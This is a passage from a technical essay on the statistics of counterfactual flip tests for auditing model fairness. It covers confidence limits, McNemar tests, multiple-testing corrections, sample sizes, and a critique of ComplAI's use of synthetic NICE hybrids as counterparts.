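One flip refutes the claim that the model never uses sex, however small the dataset. Claims about how often decisions flip, or whether the flips mostly go against women, are usually about the bank's applicants in general. The calculations below are for auditors making these general claims, and they assume that the 40 women in the log are a random sample and that their outcomes are independent. A lawsuit that concerns only those 40 women doesn't need the calculations, because the count has no sampling error.

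### What zero flips can rule out

If a share π of all applicants would flip, the chance of seeing no flips among n of them is (1 − π)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit is the value of π that makes this chance 5 percent:

π_u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for early drug trials, where the absence of side effects in a few patients can make a treatment look safer than it is.

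| Women tested, with no flips | The true flip rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When no flips are seen in more than about 30 cases, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper 95% confidence limit on the flip rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this rule but also recommends checking how thorough the search for side effects was. Flip tests need the same check because 300 swaps of the sex field without a flip put a low upper limit on how often that field changes a decision, but no limit on the effect of proxies.

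Small audits can also make models look more different than the evidence warrants. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 language models on fictional cases, such as loan and sentencing decisions, by swapping names and other signs of identity. Claude Opus 4.6 had no flips in 100 cases and Qwen3-32B had five. Claude's true flip rate could be as high as 3 percent, and a two-sided exact test of the difference between the models gives p = 0.06.

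When an audit finds some flips, the auditor can calculate exact lower and upper limits on the flip rate. In the invented audit of 40 women, eight flips give a gross rate of 20 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of 9 to 36 percent.

### Whether the flips lean one way

If neither direction is more likely, each flip is like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With m for the total number of flips and s for the smaller of F+ and F−,

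p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, s)] / 2^m

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i flips out of m. (If F+ and F− are equal, p is 1.) Five flips in the same direction give p = 2/32, or 0.0625, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Six give 0.031.

| Flips in the rarer direction | Flips needed in the other for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 |

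The invented audit found six flips against women and two in their favour, which gives p = 0.29. Its net rate of 10 percent is therefore weak evidence that the model tends to disadvantage women. The p-value depends only on the pairs that flip, so it would be the same if the auditor had tested 4,000 women and found the same eight flips.

A high p-value doesn't clear the model, since many flips in each direction can balance out.

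The exact test is also more cautious than necessary. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. The rate never exceeded 3.7 percent, and with 10 to 30 pairs it averaged 0.9 percent. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed, C(m, s)/2^m, from the two-sided p-value. For five flips in the same direction, this gives 0.031 instead of 0.0625. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent in every scenario, though no theorem guarantees this.

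Choosing between the exact test and its mid-p version can change the conclusion. Fagerland and colleagues reanalyse a study of 21 children before and after a stem-cell transplant, in which seven developed overreactive airways and one recovered. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p version gives 0.039, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 0.05 level. An auditor should therefore choose the test before counting the flips.

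### When the flips are not independent

Either version of the test assumes that the flips are independent. In a nearest-neighbour test, one man may be the counterpart of six women, so a single decision about him could produce six flips. The formula would still give 0.031, but the evidence would be closer to that from a single coin toss. Swap tests avoid this problem if each woman appears only once, but flips from ten versions of one résumé would not be independent.

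Ranked shortlists create a different kind of dependence, because a candidate can enter a list of fixed length only when another leaves. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) generated 100 candidates for each of five jobs, rewrote the résumés to signal characteristics such as age or disability, and ranked them again. They counted a flip whenever a candidate entered or left the top ten for a job, and used McNemar's test to compare the number entering with the number leaving. These numbers must be equal, so p must be 1, however biased the ranking is. At the highest flip rate they report, 16 percent of the 50 shortlisted candidates (eight people) dropped out and 1.8 percent of the other 450 (also eight) got in.

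The design also cannot detect a uniform penalty, because it ranks the rewritten résumés only against each other. If the model deducted the same amount from every applicant with a disability, the order would stay the same and no decision would flip. An auditor should instead change one candidate at a time and leave the competitors unchanged.

### Measures that ignore direction

Some audits report the absolute value of the net flip rate, |F+ − F−| / n_d. This can never be negative, so chance differences can't average out to zero. If ten flips have no true direction, the expected absolute difference is

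10 × C(10, 5) / 2^10 = 2.46

In a group of 50 women, the score would average 0.05, although the correct answer is zero.

Reporting only the worst of several groups exaggerates the result further. If each group has 50 members and ten flips that are equally likely to go either way, the highest score averages about 0.10 across five groups and 0.12 across ten groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses a signed measure of the largest gap, which shows who is worse off. But keeping the sign doesn't remove the bias from picking the largest of several noisy numbers.

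A small sample can even get the direction wrong, and an absolute score would hide this. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, drew 50 samples at each of four sizes from a collection of biographies and trained a model on each to predict people's occupations. With 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, most models were worse at recognising female surgeons than male ones, but for some the gap was the other way round. Samples of this size may sound large, but a sample of 10,000 left only 41 predicted surgeons in the test data. (Some of the variation comes from retraining the model each time, which an auditor of a single fixed model would not face.)

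Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same problem affects common summaries of how much a model's performance varies between groups. They tested six, including the gap between the best and worst groups, and in simulations all six overstated the true variation. For the variance they derive the size of the error. If Y_k is the measured performance in group k, μ_k is the true performance and σ_k² is the sampling variance of Y_k, then

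expected variance of the Y_k = variance of the μ_k + average of the σ_k²

Suppose a model is 80 percent accurate for each of 100 groups, with 50 people in each. The true variance in accuracy across groups is zero, but the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. Subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance from the variance of the measured accuracies corrects for this.

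The flip test has an equally simple correction. If the flips have no true direction, (F+ − F−)² averages exactly F+ + F−, so the auditor can subtract the number of flips from the squared difference. A seven–three split gives 16 − 10 = 6, and a six–four split gives 4 − 10 = −6. The corrected values average zero when there is no true direction, provided the auditor keeps the negative ones.

### Why resampling can make it worse

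Auditors often calculate uncertainty with a bootstrap. They redraw people from the data with replacement many times, recalculate the measure each time, and take the middle 95 percent of the results. Lum and colleagues found that this fails for the variance between groups, even after their correction. The original sample already contains one round of sampling noise, and each redraw adds another. Their correction removes only one round, so the bootstrap results are still too high.

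Their remedy is to subtract both. The table shows how often the supposed 95 percent interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations with 100 groups.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
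| Unequal performance, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups really were equal, the ordinary bootstrap missed this every time.

Lum and colleagues then trained a classifier on Adult and compared how well it identified high earners across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest age group made up about 0.1 percent of the test data, roughly 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated a definite disparity by both race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data were consistent with no disparity but didn't rule one out.

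### A test that adapts to group size

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose changing the method when a group is small. They compare a group's acceptance rate with everyone else's instead of counting flips. If all four counts (people accepted and refused, inside and outside the group) are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which divides the gap between the rates by its estimated standard error. Otherwise they use a Bayesian estimate with a flat prior, which in effect adds one imaginary person to each count. A computer then draws many plausible pairs of acceptance rates, and the test reports a disparity if the middle 95 percent of the resulting gaps excludes zero.

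The table gives both intervals for four groups in Adult, in percentage points.

| Group | Members | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race recorded as "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

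The Wald interval is far too narrow for the group of two. The model refuses both girls, so the estimated variance of their acceptance rate is zero and the formula includes no uncertainty about that rate. Bootstrapping gives the same interval because resampling two refusals always produces two refusals.

The Bayesian interval is much more sensible, but its flat prior sets the group's expected acceptance rate at 50 percent, when the model accepts only about 20 percent of other people. This skews the interval for the two girls towards the model favouring them, even though it refused both.

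Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how many people in a group of ten a model must refuse for the test to report a disadvantage. The minimum is six if the model refuses 30 percent of people overall, eight if it refuses 40 percent, and nine if it refuses 50 percent. If the model refuses 90 percent of people, the test cannot find a significant disadvantage in a group with fewer than 35 members, even if the model refuses all of them.

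The Bayesian intervals are described as calibrated for any sample size, but this isn't quite true if "calibrated" means a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Suppose the model refuses 30 percent of the time both in a group of ten and in a large group outside it. It will refuse six or more of the ten 4.7 percent of the time, and none of them 2.8 percent of the time. The test reports a disparity in both cases, so its false-alarm rate is about 7.6 percent.

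Ferrara and colleagues trained models on 20 random splits of the Adult and COMPAS data and compared their test with a fixed rule that reports any gap above 10 points. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule reported a violation in about half the splits, while their test never did. For one large Adult group, the fixed rule missed a gap that was small but statistically significant. The experiments show that the test is more consistent, but they don't show that it is more often correct, because neither dataset has a known right answer.

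The exact cut-off for switching between the Wald test and the Bayesian estimate hardly matters. Over all groups and splits in Adult, the method found 1,097 violations with the cut-off at either 30 or 1,000, although it used the Bayesian estimate far more often at 1,000. With the cut-off at 1, it used the Wald test for many small groups and found 1,159. An auditor with little data could reasonably use the Bayesian version throughout.

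Ferrara and colleagues leave counterfactual tests to future work, but the Bayesian idea is easy to apply to them. The auditor can put a flat prior on the share of flips that go against women. After five flips, all against women, the 95 percent interval for this share runs from 54 to nearly 100 percent. The interval excludes 50 percent, which agrees with the mid-p test.

### How many people an audit needs

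An auditor who can choose the sample size should calculate it before starting. Let q be the expected gross flip rate and r the expected net rate. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the direction at the 5 percent level, a swap test needs about

n = [1.96 √q + 0.84 √(q − r²)]² / r²

women. The invented audit had q = 0.20 and r = 0.10. If those were the true rates, the auditor would need

n = [1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.436]² / 0.01 ≈ 155

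women, nearly four times as many as the 40 tested. Programs such as Stata's *power pairedproportions* do this calculation.

| Flips against women | Flips in their favour | Net rate | Women needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 77 |
| 15% | 5% | 10% | 155 |
| 25% | 15% | 10% | 312 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 1,568 |

For the same net rate, the lean is harder to detect when flips go in both directions. If the flips split three to one, the auditor needs about 31 of them, and finding that many takes more women when flips are rarer. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* describes the same pattern for paired yes-or-no data in general.

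Comparing separate groups takes many more people than a swap test. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, calculate that an audit needs 855 people to detect a gap between acceptance rates of 35 and 44 percent. By their formula, the invented audit would need about 680 men and women to detect its gap between 62.5 and 72.5 percent. The swap test needs only 155 women because each woman is her own comparison.

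Their formula and the one above rely on large-sample approximations. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) uses a bound that holds at any sample size, and finds that it takes 11,903 examples to be 95 percent confident that an observed five-point gap in accuracy is real. The usual approximation would require about 1,540 if the groups are of equal size and accuracy is near 50 percent. Most of the difference arises because the bound covers the worst case, and few small audits could collect enough examples to meet it.

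It's easy to overestimate an audit's power. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether flip rates exceeded 5 percent, a floor that allows for random variation in the models' output. With 50 cases, an exact test against that floor requires at least six flips. The chance of detecting a true rate of 10 percent is then 38 percent, not the 80 percent they state. Their main experiment gave each model ten cases for each combination of subject and type of swap. At that size the test requires three flips, and the chance of detection falls to 7 percent.

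### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests every combination of two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands runs 40 tests. If each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 percent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 groups, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00125, and a group needs 11 flips in the same direction instead of six. Few small groups will have that many. The correction remains valid when groups overlap, as "women" and "Black women" do, but it may be stricter than necessary. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends it for independent groups and warns that overlapping groups need more care.

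The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The auditor sorts the G p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/G, and flags the first k groups. Suppose seven of the 40 groups each have eight flips, all in the same direction, so each has p = 0.0078. The threshold for the seventh is 0.05 × 7/40 = 0.00875, so the procedure flags all seven, while Bonferroni flags none. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that if no group is really worse off, every flag is false, so the procedure limits the chance of any flag at all.

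*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that the procedure works with its bootstrap p-values when groups don't overlap or the outcome is yes or no. The proof is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee that the procedure works for a group of 12. An auditor of small groups should use exact or mid-p values in the procedure instead.

Correcting for many tests can also leave an audit with almost no power. Basu and Chakraborty ran 330 tests, so the result for one combination of model, subject and swap could be significant on its own only with a p-value below 0.00015. With ten cases, that requires at least five flips. Four flips would be significant only if at least six other tests gave results as strong.

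It would be wrong to report such groups as fair. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that an estimate with too little power is not evidence that no disparity exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such groups unresolved and reporting their size, confidence interval and the smallest disparity the audit could have detected. It also suggests checking other evidence, such as the features the model uses. For a flip test, the auditor could also query the model with invented members of the group.

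### What scores add

If the auditor can see the model's scores, every woman provides information, not only those near the cut-off.

Suppose that being female lowers the score by two points on average, that the effect varies between women with a standard deviation of four points, and that it moves 4 percent of women from acceptance to refusal and none the other way. An auditor needs about (2.8 × 4/2)², or 32, women to detect the average shift with 80 percent power. The auditor needs about 200 to detect the direction from flips, because that requires at least six flips. In the COMPAS audit, Barach found that the recorded race lowered African-American defendants' scores by 1.21 points on average, although few decisions flipped.

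Scores can also reveal shifts too small to matter. Yashwant and colleagues compared scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the shifts by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. Across 500 pairs, résumés that signalled an older woman with a disability scored 0.0074 higher than the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift remained significant after correction for 90 tests (p = 0.003), but it was well within the tolerance of 0.02 they had set, and it favoured the group an auditor would expect to be disadvantaged. An auditor should therefore report the size and direction of a shift along with its p-value, and count how many decisions it changes.

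The advantage of scores is much less certain in a matched test, which compares two different people. Match error affects the scores in almost every pair, but it affects decisions only near the cut-off. If the men in the log earn slightly more than the women they are matched with, the average score gap will also reflect that difference, and more data will only make the gap look more significant.

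## Adding synthetic people to the comparison group

If the nearest man in the data is too unlike a woman to serve as her counterpart, an auditor who can query the model can invent a more similar one. *ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) proposes this as a correction to the flip test for small datasets. The tool it describes, also called ComplAI, scores a model on five qualities, including fairness and accuracy, and combines the scores into one "trust factor". A firm can set a minimum for each score and block any model that falls short, so an error in the fairness score can determine whether the firm uses a model.

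De and colleagues argue that the ordinary nearest-neighbour test is inaccurate on small datasets because it can only use the people in the dataset. They are right about the problem, but whether adding synthetic people helps depends on how those people are generated.

### How NICE invents a person

ComplAI uses an algorithm that Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, designed to explain decisions to the people affected. It looks for a small change to an application that would reverse the decision. In this literature a "counterfactual" is a record that gets a different decision, whereas a flip test needs a counterpart from a different group. To keep the two apart, we can call the records that NICE produces hybrids. The algorithm has four steps:

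1. Find the nearest person in the training data who got the opposite decision and whom the model classified correctly.
2. List the features on which the two people differ.
3. For each of these features, copy the neighbour's value into the first person's record and query the model. Keep the copy that scores best on a chosen criterion.
4. Stop if the decision has changed. Otherwise repeat step 3 with the remaining features.

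The search always succeeds, because copying every feature reproduces the neighbour. The distance is Gower's without the final division by the number of features.

Suppose a model accepts anyone whose income minus debt is at least 50 (all amounts in thousands). It refuses a person with an income of 48 and a debt of 2, and the nearest person it accepts has an income of 60 and a debt of 5. Distances are unscaled for simplicity.

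| Record (income, debt) | Income minus debt | Decision | Distance from the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person (48, 2) | 46 | refused | 0 |
| Neighbour (60, 5) | 55 | accepted | 15 |
| Hybrid with the neighbour's income (60, 2) | 58 | accepted | 12 |
| Hybrid with the neighbour's debt (48, 5) | 43 | refused | 3 |

NICE returns (60, 2), which is closer than the real neighbour. The model would also accept (52, 2), which is closer still at a distance of 4, but NICE can't find that record because it only copies values from the neighbour.

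The criterion in step 3 can be the change in the model's score, that change per unit of distance, or a combination of the change and the hybrid's plausibility. Brughmans and colleagues measure plausibility with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records and reconstructs unusual ones less accurately. In tests on 40 datasets, they found that more plausible hybrids tended to be further away or to require more changes. But they evaluated the hybrids as explanations and used only datasets with at least 500 rows, so their results don't show that a hybrid makes a good counterpart in a fairness audit, especially one with only 300 rows.

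### How ComplAI scores the enlarged dataset

ComplAI's first algorithm goes through the groups in turn, for example men and women. It runs NICE on every member, filters the resulting hybrids by their recorded group, and adds them to the real people. The second algorithm runs a flip test on the enlarged dataset:

1. Divide each feature by its mean absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values vary.
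2. For each member of a group, find the single nearest person outside it.
3. Count the flips and compute FT = |F+ − F−| / (size of the group).
4. Convert this to a fairness score, 1 − FT, so that 1 is best. (ComplAI multiplies it by 100.)
5. Take the lowest score among the groups, then the lowest among the protected attributes.

The hybrids can serve as counterparts, but they also count as members of the group under test, which increases the denominator in step 3.

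The absolute value removes any indication of who is worse off, and flips in opposite directions still cancel out. Taking the two minima then reduces the result to one group's score on one attribute. Like other absolute and worst-group measures, this one counts chance differences between groups as unfairness.

### The reported improvement

De and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of four datasets and tested each model for differences by sex, first with real people only and then with synthetic people added.

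| Dataset | Rows | Score for men | Score for women | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 890 | 0.34 → 0.90 | 0.29 → 0.59 | 0.29 → 0.59 |
| Adult income | 48,000 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| Medical insurance | 1,338 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.98 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.83 |

The last insurance figure should be 0.97 if the final score is the lower of the two.

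They interpret the rise as a correction, arguing that distant neighbours had made the models look unfair and closer ones removed the error. But nobody knew the right score for any of these models, and a test that gave every model a 1 would also raise the scores, so the rise alone doesn't show that the test became more accurate.

The changes also don't follow the size of the dataset. The final score rose by 0.01 on both Adult and Heart Disease, the smallest dataset, although Adult has about 158 times as many rows. This doesn't fit De and colleagues' explanation that the effect is smaller on Adult because it has more data. The score for women fell on both datasets.

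### Why the hybrids push acceptance rates towards one half

The same experiment includes a disparate-impact measure, which divides the smaller of two figures by the larger. These appear to be the shares of men and women with the favourable outcome.

| Dataset | Men | Women | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 0.08 → 0.48 | 0.82 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.97 |
| Adult income | 0.75 → 0.54 | 0.92 → 0.56 | 0.81 → 0.95 |
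| Medical insurance | 0.29 → 0.31 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.69 → 0.77 |
| Heart disease | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.48 | 0.58 → 0.96 |

(The first Titanic ratio should be about 0.10. On Adult, the favourable outcome was apparently a low predicted income, since far fewer than 75 percent of the men are high earners.)

On the Titanic data, the model predicted survival for 82 percent of women and 8 percent of men. Adding hybrids made these rates almost equal without any change to the model, because every hybrid gets the opposite prediction from the person it came from. Suppose the model predicts survival for 82 of 100 women, and each woman gains one female hybrid. The model then predicts death for 82 of the hybrids and survival for 18, so it predicts survival for 100 of the 200 records. The same arithmetic gives 50 percent for men, or for any other group under any model. Three of the four datasets come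 close to this, and De and colleagues don't explain why the fourth, Medical Insurance, doesn't.

When the group's own acceptance rate is 50 percent, the fairness score also can't fall below 0.5, however the model treats women. This is because the net flip rate is the counterparts' acceptance rate minus the group's own, so it can't exceed 50 percentage points in either direction. The corrected Titanic score for women, 0.59, is therefore close to the lowest possible. It means that the counterparts' rate was 41 points away from 50 percent, so that rate could have been either 9 or 91 percent.

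Enlarging the tested group can change the score even if every match is perfect. Suppose a lender requires income minus debt to be at least 50 for women and 40 for men. Four women apply, and NICE makes a hybrid of each by copying values from the nearest woman who got the opposite decision. Each woman, real or hybrid, has a male match who is identical except for sex.

| Real woman (income, debt) | Her decision | Counterpart's decision | Hybrid | Its decision | Counterpart's decision |
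|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 2 | refused | accepted | 60, 2 | accepted | accepted |
| 50, 4 | refused | accepted | 60, 4 | accepted | accepted |
| 46, 1 | refused | accepted | 60, 1 | accepted | accepted |
| 60, 5 | accepted | accepted | 50, 5 | refused | accepted |

Three of the four real women would have succeeded as men, so the correct fairness score is 0.25. With the hybrids included, four of the eight records flip and the score rises to 0.50. The real women had no match error to remove, so the score rose only because the test added four synthetic women, three of whom the lender treats like men.

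Adding hybrids can also make a fair model look less fair if few of the real women are near the cut-off. NICE stops as soon as the decision changes, so many hybrids may lie near the cut-off, where a small mismatch is enough to cause a flip. This may be why the women's score on Adult fell from 1.00 to 0.96.

Hybrids also affect which man becomes a woman's counterpart. For an accepted man, NICE adds a similar man whom the model refuses, and for a refused man, it adds a similar man whom the model accepts. The woman's counterpart is whichever of the two is closer to her. Near the cut-off, this can produce flips in both directions, which cancel in |F+ − F−|, and ComplAI doesn't report the gross flip rate.

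### What a swap test would show on the Titanic data

De and colleagues could have checked the Titanic result with a swap test. NICE already queries the model repeatedly for each passenger, and a swap needs only one more query. The gap between men and women is so large that the model almost certainly took sex as an input. A logistic regression without interaction terms gives sex a fixed weight, so changing "female" to "male" would lower every woman's predicted chance of survival.

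The ordinary test gives a rough idea of how many predictions would change. Its score of 0.29 for women means that their nearest male neighbours had a predicted survival rate 71 points below the women's 82 percent, or about 11 percent. If the women themselves would do about as badly as these men once recorded as male, a swap would flip roughly 70 percent of their predictions. The correct score would then be near 0.3, and the correction would have moved the result away from it. The neighbours may have differed from the women in cabin class or age, so only the swap itself could settle the figure. (Women really did survive more often, so a flip here shows that the model uses sex, not that anyone acted unjustly.)

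The argument for closer counterparts also leads to the swap test, because the closest possible man to any woman is her own record with the sex field changed, at a distance of zero. An auditor who can run NICE can always create this record, but neither is possible with only a log.

Matched counterparts are still useful because they can expose proxies. To do that, the invented men need to resemble the men who actually apply, including any differences from women in job history or income. The generators that FlipTest uses at least try to reproduce this distribution, whereas NICE copies whatever values will reverse a decision. Querying the model with NICE's hybrids provides new information about the model, but every value in a hybrid comes from someone already in the data, so the hybrids add no evidence about male applicants in general.

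### When generated test data reduce error

Several research teams have used synthetic people to measure a model's accuracy on small groups and checked the results against a reference from real data. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) ran the best-designed of these studies, *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*. From the Adult dataset, they set aside about 2,100 rows as the auditor's test data and 19,600 as a reference. They trained a generator on only the 2,100 test rows and used it to produce the same number of synthetic records for each racial group. Over ten random draws of the test data, the synthetic records usually gave accuracy estimates closer to the reference than the real test rows did, especially for small groups. For groups defined by two features, such as race and sex, the average error in these estimates was 20.3 percentage points with the real test rows and 11.9 with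 the synthetic records.

The generator had no information beyond the 2,100 rows. It did better because it learned how the features relate across the whole dataset and applied these relationships to the small groups. In a sample of 20 people, the accuracy estimate varies a lot by chance, and the generator's errors can be smaller than this variation. The approach works less well if the small group differs from everyone else in ways that don't show up in its few members. The generator may then make the synthetic members too much like the majority, and an audit could miss the difference it was meant to find.

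Two further experiments by van Breugel and colleagues are closer to a flip test. In one, generated data gave better estimates of the ratio between men's and women's acceptance rates within racial groups. In the other, the team estimated a model's accuracy on the ten people most similar to a given person. For three types of model, generated neighbours reduced the average error from 0.15–0.18 to 0.08–0.09, but the worst error for one type stayed at 0.50. This suggests that generated neighbours can help when real ones are distant, although the experiment did not directly test comparisons between neighbours of different sexes.

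Accuracy depends heavily on the generator. In one comparison across five racial groups, the best generator's error ranged from 0.3 to 17.6 percentage points, with the largest error in the second-largest group. Two other generators were off by 16 to 38 points for every group. For groups with fewer than ten rows, the uncertainty intervals were 0.1 to 0.2 wide, and the researchers advise collecting more data instead of adding synthetic people.

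Two medical studies find similar benefits for small groups. In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) divided intensive-care patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity, and estimated how well a model predicted deaths and long stays in each group. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) did the same for a model that detects COVID-19 in chest scans, with ten groups by age and sex. The table shows the average error of each estimate against a large set of real patients. The intensive-care errors are in AUC, and the scan errors are in the Matthews correlation coefficient, an accuracy measure that runs from −1 to 1.

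| Test | Small real sample | Generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, first intensive-care dataset | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| Deaths, second intensive-care dataset | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| Chest scans, groups with under 1,500 real images | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| Chest scans, groups with 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

The methods in the last two rows were more accurate for the small groups but much less accurate for the larger ones, so generated data shouldn't replace real data by default. The threshold of 1,500 images represents only roughly 17 people, because the small test set has about 90 images per patient.

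In the intensive-care study, the best generator beat the small real sample in 72 to 84 percent of the groups, depending on the dataset and the outcome. Two less specialised generators did so in 44 to 72 percent.

Both studies probably overstate what an auditor could achieve, because an auditor who has only the small sample can't train a generator on a large one, as the researchers did. The intensive-care generator was trained on data from the same patients used for the reference answer. The scan generator's training images make up about 72 percent of the pool the researchers drew their reference set from.

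Even a generator with this advantage can fail. In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one on their reference data for a bank's marketing campaign. The eight models they tested had true error rates of about 10 percent, but 18 to 24 percent on the generated data. The same kind of generator came much closer on Adult. The paper also proves that a model's error rates on real and generated data can differ by no more than its losses differ between the two kinds of data within each region of the feature space. This limit is reassuring only if the generator is good, which is hard to check with few real people.

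Generating many records also makes results look more precise than they are. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, describes research in which treating synthetic data as real produced biased results and badly miscalibrated confidence intervals. Such intervals don't account for error in the generator. If an auditor has records for 40 real women and generates 4,000 more, the evidence still comes from only 40 women.

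Even a small average error can be large compared with a flip test's result. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) covers audits that use generated data to protect people's privacy. Fairness measures on real and generated data differed by less than 0.1 on average, which the paper describes as a good approximation. But in the invented audit of 40 women, the entire net flip rate was 0.1.

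Real people whose correct outcomes are unknown may be a better addition than synthetic people. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) proposes adding them to a small labelled dataset and gives a method for valid inference from the combined data. A flip test can use them even more easily, because it never needs the correct outcome. An auditor with query access could submit any real records that contain the right fields and come from a similar population, such as applications that the bank never finished processing.

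### How to test the correction properly

A proper evaluation needs a known answer, and Adult is large enough to provide one. The researchers could build models that discriminate to different degrees: one that ignores sex and its proxies, one that penalises women slightly, one that penalises them heavily, and one that uses only a proxy for sex. The evaluation must include the last three because a correction that always raises the fairness score would look good on the first.

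They would also have to decide what the test is meant to estimate. If it is meant to show whether the model uses sex, the correct reference is the flip rate from a swap test on all 48,000 people. If it is meant to include the effect of proxies, the reference could be a matched test on the full dataset, though that also has some match error. The two references can differ widely for the proxy model, and a correction might bring an estimate closer to one but further from the other.

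The researchers would then draw several hundred samples of perhaps 300 people each, varying the numbers of men and women separately. On each sample they would run the ordinary matched test and ComplAI's version, and compare the net and gross flip rates with the reference. Everything the correction uses, including NICE's neighbours and the scaling of the features, would have to come from that sample. To estimate uncertainty, they should resample the real people and generate new hybrids each time, because resampling the hybrids would treat them as if they were independent observations.

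A third version would be worth including, in which hybrids serve only as counterparts and flips are counted only among real women. This would remove the floor of 0.5 and show whether closer counterparts help on their own. ComplAI's published version would almost certainly fail on the model that penalises women heavily. If 70 percent of the women would get a different decision as men, the correct score is 0.3, but the published version can't score below 0.5 however many samples the researchers draw.

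## Correcting for imperfect matches

An auditor who has only a log can't create a closer counterpart for a woman, but can estimate how much of a pair's difference comes from the mismatch and subtract it. Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, propose this correction for matched comparisons in economics. In an audit, let Y be the decision on the woman (1 for acceptance, 0 for refusal) and Y′ the decision on her nearest man. Let μ̂(x) be an estimate of the share of men with features x whom the model accepts. The corrected difference is

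(Y′ − Y) − [μ̂(x′) − μ̂(x)]

The bracketed term is the difference the auditor would expect if both people were men. Averaging the corrected differences over all the women gives a corrected net flip rate.

In the income example, where the cut-off is 50 thousand for everyone, the model refuses the woman earning 48 thousand and accepts the man closest to her in income, who earns 53 thousand, so the uncorrected difference is 1. A straight line fitted to the four men (35 refused; 53, 60 and 80 accepted) gives an acceptance rate that rises by 2.1 percentage points per thousand of income. The line therefore predicts a difference of 0.11 from the pair's 5 thousand income gap, and subtracting this leaves 0.89. Over all six women, the correction lowers the net flip rate only from 17 to 13 percent, although the correct rate is zero.

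A step describes a cut-off better than a line does, but the model's decisions about the four men show only that the step lies somewhere between 35 and 53. The corrected rate is zero if the auditor puts the step at 50, 17 percent at 44, and 33 percent at 40, although all three steps fit those decisions perfectly. Including the decisions about the women would narrow the range, but using them to estimate how the model treats men assumes that it treats both sexes alike, which the audit is meant to test.

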